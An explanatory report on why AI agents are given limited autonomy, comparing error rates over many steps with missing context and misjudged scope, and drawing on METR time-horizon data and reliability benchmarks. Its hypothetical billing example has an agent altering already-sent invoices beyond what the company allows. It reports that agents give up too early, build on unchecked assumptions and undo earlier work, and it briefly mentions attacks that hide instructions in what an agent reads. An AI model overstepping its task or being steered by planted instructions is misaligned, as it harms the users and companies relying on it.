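# Why deployed AI agents have limited autonomy: reliability or understanding of context and scope

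## What autonomy means for an AI agent, and the two explanations for its limits

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and writes text. It operates the tools by writing commands, and they are ordinary software, such as a file editor, a web browser, or a program that runs tests. The best-known agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software.

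Agents now finish long tasks, but users mostly let them run for short stretches before checking, correcting or redirecting them. The reliability explanation is that agents make too many errors over many steps, even when they know what the user wants. The context explanation is that agents lack or misuse relevant information, or misjudge what the task covers. If the reliability explanation is right, a model that makes fewer errors could be given more autonomy. But if the context explanation is right, even a model that never made such errors would need supervision, because it wouldn't know things a colleague would.

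### Inside the loop

Suppose a software company with monthly billing charges subscribers twice for the same days when they switch plans partway through a month. An engineer types an instruction to an agent, "fix the double charge." The software around the model sends it this instruction and a description of the tools it may use. The model writes a command, such as a search for the code that calculates charges. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model reads all of it and writes another command. The agent opens a file, changes a calculation, runs the tests, reads an error message, and changes the calculation again. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message instead of a command, and the engineer takes over.

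A step is a single action in this sequence, such as running a command, editing a file or using another tool. A turn is all the steps the agent takes between a person's instruction and its next stop, and there may be two of them or several hundred.

During the turn, the model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, compared what a model picked up in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in the window to working memory. When a long session fills the window, some agent software replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the agent loses any detail the summary omits unless it comes across that detail again.

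In discussions of autonomy, context means all the information relevant to the task, including information outside the model's context window. Some of it may be in a file that the agent has not opened, or known only to someone in the finance department.

The engineer's feedback also leaves the model unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. One reason to keep it that way for now is that users could otherwise teach a shared model to be racist. Tomorrow's session therefore starts with the same model as today's, plus any saved notes.

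### How people hold an agent back

Autonomy is how much an agent does and decides before a person approves, corrects or redirects it. An agent can do a lot of work while making few decisions. For example, one that converts 400 files to a new format by following an engineer's written rule decides almost nothing. An agent that picks which of last year's customers get a refund might finish in three steps, but its choice may affect the company for years.

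The engineer with the billing bug can limit the agent's autonomy in several ways. She can have it ask before every action, or only before risky ones such as changing the customer database. She can let it read billing records but not write them. She can also let it work alone and review the result before it goes live. Or her company can build a fixed workflow, in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps and the model fills in a few of them. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss products of roughly this kind in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). These products are narrow and have a lot of hand-written code for unusual cases, partly because customers may not want to be test subjects while a more general agent learns from its failures.

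These controls have different drawbacks. Requests for approval take up the user's attention. In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor noted that an agent that books flights needs adequate supervision but must not annoy the user with constant interruptions. Review at the end is less of a nuisance, but it catches only what the reviewer can see. Supervision can also be out of sight. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that driverless taxis have remote operators standing by, so a person is still involved, but from somewhere else. Counting how often a user clicks "approve" would miss that oversight.

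### Limited does not mean weak

As of late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Much of the pessimism about them predates this ability. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents "just don't work", but he was measuring them against an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a post on the interview that he prefers a different definition of an agent. Even by his own standard, Karpathy changed his mind within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November and left about 80 percent of it to agents in December. By February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy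 says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), was a dashboard for analysing video that an agent built in 30 minutes without help. Three months earlier, it would have taken him a weekend.

Other programmers describe the same change. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (April 2026), Willison estimated that about 95 percent of the code he produced was code he hadn't typed himself. Work that might once have taken a team three weeks now took perhaps three hours, and the bottleneck had moved to testing. StrongDM, a company he discusses, has a rule that nobody reads the code.

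Agents have considerable ability, so their limits need explaining. These limits also look different outside software. In a July podcast episode on forecasts of human-level AI, Robert Wiblin (2026) named the gap between clean and messy work as one of the field's four biggest unresolved questions. His examples of messy work include a real café where an AI manager has to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

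### The reliability explanation

Suppose the agent fully understands the billing task, which is to credit customers for the unused days on their old plan, but it writes code that counts the day of the switch twice. The tests pass because none of them covers a customer who switches on the last day of a month, and some customers now pay too little. More information about the company would not have prevented this mistake.

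Narayanan, the best-known proponent of the view that slips like this hold agents back, calls the problem the capability-reliability gap. In the 2024 essay, he and Kapoor describe a system that performs a task correctly 90 percent of the time as capable of the task but not reliable at it. An AI travel agent that books the right destination nine times in ten will fail as a product, because people expect software to do the same thing every time. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the techniques that get a model to 90 percent would get it to 100.

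How reliable an agent must be depends partly on whether a person reviews its output, a distinction Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan draw in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (February 2026). A reviewed tool can be less reliable because the reviewer can catch errors such as a badly named variable. For unattended work where errors have serious consequences, they think agents need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy before unreliability stops being an issue, and they do not think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

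Engineers count such figures in nines: 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, 99.9 percent is three. Karpathy's "march of nines", which he took from his years at Tesla, is the claim that every further nine costs about the same amount of work as the one before. Put as a formula, if each nine costs an amount of work *c*, then bringing the failure rate down to *f* costs

*c* × log₁₀(1/*f*).

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate, or each added "nine" of reliability, takes the same amount of work, *c*. Reaching one failure in ten takes *c*, one in a thousand takes 3*c*, and one in a hundred thousand takes 5*c*. A demonstration that works nine times out of ten therefore looks almost finished, even though the developers have done only a fifth of the work needed for five nines. Karpathy estimated that his five years at Tesla brought two or three nines. Long tasks require even greater reliability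 because the chance of a ruinous error compounds with each step.

Karpathy limits the claim to work where failure does serious harm. He includes production software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people, but not hobby projects. Narayanan also emphasises the harm errors can do. In his experience, an agent that writes research reports was more useful than one that shops on the web, because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase. This fits the caution that people show, but it does little to favour the reliability explanation over its rival. A company that fears serious errors will limit its agents' autonomy whether the errors come from slips or from ignorance of the company's rules.

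The idea that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is also a rule of thumb from self-driving cars, and nobody has shown that it applies to AI agents. Rabanser and Narayanan's group expects something similar, with the jump from 99 to 99.9 percent about as hard as the jump from 90 to 99. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own measurements would have agents fully reliable in three years, but they don't expect the trend to stay linear. Princeton's *Key Findings*, the project's online tracker, reports small overall gains over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains in highly structured settings and almost none in open-ended ones. Slips alone may not explain that contrast, because open-ended tasks also leave more for the agent to find out or guess.

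### The context explanation

Now suppose the agent writes flawless code. It fixes the double charge and correctly recalculates last month's invoices so that the affected customers see the right amounts. But this company never alters an invoice after sending it. The finance department issues a separate credit note, because its closed accounts have to match the documents that customers hold. Nobody wrote the rule down, since everyone who works on billing learns it in their first few weeks, so even an agent with 99.999% accuracy would break it.

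Patel (2025) made the general case in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours building small tools around language models for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, but their lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. A human editor gets better over months by noticing what works with the audience and what the boss likes, whereas the user of a model can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving written advice to the next one, who has never played.

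Patel grants that models learn something within a session. After he has rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph are good, but it loses everything it has learned when the session ends. That was why he still paid people for work that a model could technically do, and why he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped at that point. In a follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he took the labs' spending as support for his view. They were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be odd if the models were about to learn such things on the job as people do.

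Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came at the matter from a puzzle about email. In spring 2025 the best models could complete software tasks of about an hour, in skilled human working time, at a 50 percent success rate. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and models write perfectly good ones. So why were people still writing their own? Ho went through messages from his own inbox. To answer one about a possible job, a model would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. A follow-up to an earlier conversation required knowing what the two people had said. A request for advice about working in Epoch's field called for some idea of how Epoch works on the inside. In most of these cases the obstacle was a fact or a preference that the model had no way of knowing. (A request for feedback on technical work was different, since there he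 thought the model lacked the expertise.)

The context explanation covers three different failures, and the billing task can produce all of them.

- **Missing context** is relevant information that the agent was never given and cannot look up. The credit-note rule is missing context as long as it exists only in people's heads.
- **Context handling** is finding and using information that is already in the agent's input or memory. Suppose the rule is in a file that the agent read early on, and a later summary dropped it. Patel describes a real case much like this: Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard for, because the reason for it had not made it into the summary of the session.
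- **Scope** is what a task includes, what it excludes, which actions it permits and what counts as done. "Fix the double charge" may or may not include repaying customers who have already paid twice. An agent can know every rule about invoices and still guess wrong about that.

Missing context and misjudged scope call for different remedies. For missing context, somebody has to get the information to the agent, and much of the difficulty lies outside the model. Ho thinks it would be easy to give an agent access to his calendar, but catching it up on what people said in person would mean recording their conversations, which raises problems of privacy, security and social norms. A longer instruction or a well-timed question might be enough to correct misjudged scope.

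Context-handling failures are the hardest to classify. If an agent ignored a rule that was in its context window, many people would call it unreliable. This report counts that as a context failure because the agent failed to use information it had, rather than failing to execute a correct plan. But the distinction isn't sharp, and drawing the line elsewhere can considerably change a tally of failures.

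The people on each side also give some weight to the other explanation. Ho gives reliability as a separate reason and estimates, using what he calls a naive extrapolation, that requiring a 99 percent success rate would shrink the one-hour tasks of spring 2025 to under a minute. Karpathy, in the same interview as the march of nines, complained that agents don't remember what they are told. Narayanan lists "context issues" among half a dozen barriers to useful assistants, along with cost and attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

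### How much work needs learning on the job?

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay but objected in the comments that, on most useful tasks, agents run into some limit other than learning first. In software engineering, for example, agents at the time failed to match what a person could do in three hours, and he thought the usual reason was that they were bad at acting as agents or just confused. A person can't accumulate months of experience in three hours, so that kind of learning could not explain the gap. This was a fair point in June 2025. Agents now complete much longer tasks, so the comparison is dated, but the general objection still applies. To show that learning is the bottleneck, one has to find tasks where the agent fails and a capable newcomer with the same documents would succeed only after some time in the job.

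Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put a similar objection to Patel in person on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that the model's lack of familiarity with the codebase, or a sense that it hadn't worked at the company for a year, was not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. Amodei sells the product, so he isn't a neutral source, but he is in a position to see a great many complaints. Patel answered that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his view, because if reading the code gives the model everything that a new employee would take six months to learn, the model doesn't need to learn on the job.

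Both explanations can be right. A codebase records what the program does and sometimes why, and an agent can read it in minutes, but it may well omit that finance dislikes altered invoices. If Patel is correct, agents should get more freedom on tasks that leave a thorough written record than on equally long and difficult tasks that don't. Amodei's account of what stood in the way of an AI video editor was closer to the reliability explanation. He said models first had to become reliable at using a computer, and could then study the old edits and ask the staff questions.

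### A possible common cause

Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that reliability was a separate problem. In her exchange with Narayanan, she suggested that one or two abilities might still be below human level, and that reliability would follow once they caught up. She named noticing and correcting one's own errors, and learning without large amounts of easily collected data. She worried about a false story in which the models are already excellent and only the slow work of raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond delays their effects. Narayanan conceded that a capability-reliability gap did not have to take a long time to close, though he still thought it most likely would.

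In his comment on Patel, Greenblatt arrives at nearly the same two weaknesses as Cotra, although Cotra started from agents that make mistakes and Greenblatt from agents that don't learn. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting after very few examples, and that current models are worse at both. In the billing task, an agent that checked its own work properly would find the day it had counted twice, and an agent that learned from a single correction would need to be told about credit notes only once.

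It would still get the first invoice wrong, unless it asked. Karpathy's complaints after he began using agents suggest that failing to ask is a real weakness. In early 2026 he wrote that the simple syntax errors had gone, but that models still made subtler mistakes of the kind a hasty junior developer makes. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they did not ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. He advised watching them "like a hawk" on any code that matters. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that the two explanations overlap. The agent alters the invoice because it lacks a rule and also because it doesn't suspect that there might be one. A new employee might well have asked someone in finance before changing an invoice that had already gone out to a customer.

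Narayanan was more doubtful that better judgement makes up for a poor grasp of the situation. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he wins every time. When he asked why he won, models would say he was good at reading robot minds, missing the fact that in a chat one player moves before the other. In 2025 a newer model, o3-mini, recognised that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but still got confused about whose turn it was. His intuition was that stronger reasoning would not fix this, though he said that experimental evidence could change his mind. If he is right, an agent could become very good at catching its own mistakes and still misunderstand its task.

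## How reliable each step must be: the arithmetic of long tasks

The reliability explanation rests on multiplication. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to fix the double charge, and each step has a 95 percent chance of leaving no error that later ruins the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a slip at one makes a slip at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through two steps is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and the chance of getting through all 20 is 36 percent. With per-step reliability *p* and *n* steps,

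probability of success = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets 19 steps in 20 right would therefore fail at this task nearly two times in three.

Solving the formula for *p* gives the per-step reliability that a target requires. To succeed with probability *R* over *n* steps, an agent needs

*p* = *R*^(1/*n*).

For a 90 percent chance of success over 100 steps, *p* has to be about 0.9989, which allows one error that ruins the task in roughly 950 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is one in roughly 9,500, so a task ten times as long needs errors to be about ten times as rare. Differences in per-step reliability that would be hard to notice by watching a dozen steps have a large effect over a long task. A 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time at a per-step reliability of 99 percent, 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent, and 99 percent of the time at 99.99 percent.

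### Errors that the agent repairs

Agents make plenty of errors that do no lasting harm. They mistype a file name, read the error message and try again. Let *e* be the chance of an error at any step and *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs before the task ends. Only the unrepaired ones count against it, so

*p* = 1 − *e*(1 − *r*).

An agent that errs at one step in 100 but repairs nine errors in ten performs like one that errs at one step in 1,000 and repairs nothing. Over 100 steps, the repairs raise its success rate from 37 to 90 percent. Repairing more errors therefore has the same effect on the final result as making fewer, and it may be easier where errors are easy to see. A failing test reveals a broken calculation within seconds, but nothing alerts the agent if it counts a day twice. Even if the agent notices an error, it is hard to repair once the invoice has gone to a customer.

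Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, although its failures came from harder tasks. In half of its failures, o1 gave up too early. The formula doesn't fit such failures well, because a model can give up too early without getting any single step wrong.

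### How reliable is reliable enough?

The engineer can review the agent's fix before it goes live, or she can let it go live unseen. Suppose a review costs *c* and catches every failure, and an undetected failure costs *L*. If she reviews, she pays *c* every time. If she doesn't, she pays *L* whenever the agent fails, which comes to (1 − *p*_task) × *L* on average, where *p*_task is the agent's success rate on the whole task. Unattended work is cheaper when

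*p*_task > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Say her review takes $50 of her time and a billing error costs $10,000 in refunds, apologies and lost customers. She should then stop reviewing only if the agent succeeds at least 99.5 percent of the time. If the task takes 100 steps, the agent can make one error that ruins the task in about 20,000 steps, or one error of any kind in 2,000 if it repairs nine in ten. For a prototype in which a failure costs $100, a success rate of 50 percent is enough. The same agent can therefore warrant very different amounts of autonomy on two tasks of equal length and difficulty.

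The Princeton group's figure of 99.9 to 99.999 percent for unattended work with serious consequences is the break-even threshold when a failure costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a review. If a review costs $50, that is a loss of $50,000 to $5 million per failure.

Cheaper review raises the bar. If good tooling cuts the engineer's review to $5, the agent needs 99.95 percent before she should skip it, so an agent may improve and still not earn more autonomy. Poor review lowers the bar. If she catches only half of the failures, the threshold falls to 99 percent, because her $50 now buys half as much protection. (The general formula is 1 − *c*/(*dL*), where *d* is the share of failures that she catches. It leaves out the cost of redoing rejected work.)

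She also has to know *p*_task, which is expensive to estimate. To be 95 percent confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 200 tasks, she would need to see about 600 successes in a row on similar, independent tasks. Reviewing them at $50 each would cost $30,000. That might be worthwhile for a company with thousands of nearly identical billing changes, but a company whose tasks all differ may never collect the evidence, even if the agent is reliable enough.

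### How METR measures a time horizon

Errors that ruin a task are hard to count step by step in real work, so most of the evidence concerns whole tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its method, introduced by Kwa and colleagues, relates an agent's success rate to how long the same task takes a skilled person.

The researchers first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

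METR then paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of these tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher estimate where METR had no usable attempts. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

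probability of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* and *β* are two numbers fitted to the agent, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number *β* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and *β* = 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so a task a quarter as long as the horizon has odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of success.

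METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, states that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions.

This also means that the number of agent steps in an hour of human work can vary. If an agent needed 100 steps for a task at its 50 percent horizon, its per-step reliability would be 0.5^(1/100), or about 99.3 percent. If it needed 500 steps, its per-step reliability would be about 99.86 percent.

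### What the estimates show

In the first set of results, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks and found a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023.

Measurement then became harder because METR had few tasks left that the agents couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February, was 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In March,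 METR (2026) explained that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to a fifth. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours.

METR published its next round of measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, the models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

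*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a higher figure, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. That figure was converted from another index of model ability, and Naam's point is that it is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for research work inside the company.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR had excluded those attempts because its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons (METR, 2026).

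The more serious gap for the engineer is that her threshold was 99.5 percent, and METR reports no time horizon for success rates above 80 percent. METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Under the rule used earlier, showing 99 percent reliability would take about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure, compared with 600 for 99.5 percent. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Any statement about 99 percent reliability therefore depends on the shape of a curve fitted mostly to much lower success rates.

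### A constant risk of failure

The simplest shape follows from *p*ⁿ. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for each further minute of human work in a task, it faces the same chance of failing, given that it hasn't failed yet. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *T*₅₀ is the half-life:

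probability of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one by doing eight hours' work twice.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter to fit instead of two. The curve could arise if a task is a series of subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and the agent seldom repairs earlier mistakes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents work this way.

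If the hazard is constant, meaning an agent's risk of failure per unit of time stays the same throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine takes about two more years. This resembles Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each nine takes a constant amount of work rather than a constant amount of time.

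Human testers did not follow the same curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard rate they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks. They actually succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier failures, but he also pointed out that pooling testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

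### A risk that falls with length

Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one number, *k*, to the constant-hazard formula:

probability of success = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

Over the course of a task, the hazard stays constant if *k* = 1, rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. The estimate for humans was about 0.37. At *k* = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40 percent of the hazard one hour in, compared with about 23 percent for humans.

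Ord was convinced because every model had a *k* below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

To find the horizon at a success rate *q*, set the formula equal to *q*, take logarithms and solve for *t*:

*T*(*q*) = *T*₅₀ × (ln(1/*q*) / ln 2)^(1/*k*).

The table below applies this to a 50% horizon of five hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.5. The human row shows what the human value of *k* would imply at the same horizon.

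| Value of *k* | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 97 minutes | 46 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (agents) | 45 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 31% |

A lower *k* raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. An agent with *k* = 0.6 is three times as likely to complete the 20-hour task as it would be with a constant hazard, but the longest task it can do with 99 percent reliability shrinks from four minutes to 16 seconds. People make careless mistakes even on very short tasks, so the human figure of 0.2 seconds is less absurd than it looks. METR's professionals failed 13 of 249 attempts at tasks meant to take 30 seconds or less.

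The measured ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons offers a rough check. A constant hazard implies a ratio of about 3, and *k* = 0.6 implies 6.6. Kwa and colleagues' range of four to six lies between them. Opus 4.6 had a ratio of nearly 14 on METR's first estimate, well outside that range, which would require a *k* of about 0.43. This might reflect a more human pattern, or just noise in a 50% horizon that METR could barely measure. Ord had expected a more human value for Opus 4.5 for much the same reason, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for the other agents.

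The shape also affects how long it will take to reach higher reliability. At *k* = 0.6, each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about 46 instead of ten. The 99% horizon then reaches a given length about six years after the 50% horizon does at a seven-month doubling time, and a little under four years after at the faster pace that METR measured for recent models. Both figures assume that *k* stays constant while the hazard falls by the same factor throughout a task. The similar growth of the 50% and 80% horizons suggests that this is roughly true.

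METR's logistic curve (which statisticians call log-logistic, because it uses the logarithm of time) also implies a hazard that eventually falls, and in Hamilton's comparison it fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree in the middle of the range, where most of the data are. But Ord warns that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. At that ratio, the 16-second horizon in the example would be about five minutes under the logistic curve. Somebody who required 99% reliability before leaving an agent alone with two-minute tasks would do so under the logistic curve but not under the Weibull. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but concludes that nobody knows which is right.

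### Why the risk might fall

METR's data don't establish that the hazard falls because agents that get through the first hour have settled into the task and correct their mistakes. The data record whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the hazard comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer tasks.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same fall in risk. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50 percent risk of failure for each hour of human work, and the other half carry 2 percent. The average risk in the first hour is 26 percent. By the sixth hour, nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, so the risk in that hour is under 4 percent, even though no agent has repaired a mistake. Ord raised this possibility himself in 2025, and noted that every individual task could still have a constant hazard.

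Outcomes vary a great deal by task. GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across the whole dataset, repeated attempts by the same model at the same task all ended the same way in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with chances that depended only on the model and the task's length, the figure would have been about 60 percent. A 50 percent success rate therefore often reflects a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, more than an even chance at each task. If a user could tell in advance which tasks the agent can do, she could safely leave it alone with many more tasks than its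 average success rate suggests.

The two statisticians also found that tasks taking humans between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, whereas outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. This is difficult to reconcile with any account in which each extra minute adds its own risk of failure. It also means that progress from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

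### What a decay curve leaves open

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) interpreted the results largely in line with the reliability explanation. Agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with a lack of skills or knowledge for single steps. That interpretation is reasonable for these tasks, because METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, and generally gives its human testers the same instructions as the agents. A task that depended on an unwritten rule, such as one about credit notes, would not fit the suite.

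For the same reason, the horizons can't measure how often missing context ruins work in a real company. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers with little or no knowledge of the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Even within the suite, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents had trouble when they needed to look for relevant information, which is a failure of context handling.

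Two agents in the billing department might both have a 50% horizon of five hours but fail for different reasons. The first understands everything but occasionally slips, so each hour of human work in a task brings a 13% chance of an error that ruins it. The second never slips, but each hour of work brings a 13% chance that it will fail because of a rule nobody wrote down. Their success rates fall along the same curve, so the engineer should review both under the same conditions. If a better model halved the rate of slips, the first agent's horizon would double to ten hours, while the second's would stay at five.

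## Experiments on consistency and long execution

An experimenter can distinguish execution errors from failures caused by missing rules by giving the agent every rule it needs. If the agent still fails, the reason can't be ignorance of how the company works. Several experiments come close to this, using customer requests with a written policy, questions with one correct answer, long sums, and a puzzle whose rules fit in a few lines. Some failures still come from mishandling context, such as misreading a policy or overlooking a file, but most are errors in carrying out fully specified tasks.

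### Repeating the same task

An agent that completes 60 percent of billing tasks might succeed at the same 60 percent every time, or it might have a 60 percent chance of completing each task. Its pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, is the same in both cases.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure that tells the two cases apart. In their benchmark, the agent works for an airline or an online shop. It talks to a customer whom another language model simulates, follows a written policy on matters such as refunds, and changes records in a database. The researchers ran each task several times and estimated pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n*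 attempts. Six successes in eight attempts give a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54 percent. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with *k* while pass^k falls.)

On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61 percent but a pass^8 of only about 25 percent, a large drop that people often cite as proof of unreliability. But its failures were concentrated in some tasks, as they were in METR's data, and it nearly always got a sizeable group of tasks right. If it had had an independent 61 percent chance of success at every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 percent.

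### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics along four dimensions, based on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields define reliability.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
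| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool faults; after changes to data formats and tools; after rewording of the instruction |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it will fail? | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (confidence is higher for successes than for failures); Brier score (a combination of the two) |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Share of runs with no violation; severity of the violations |

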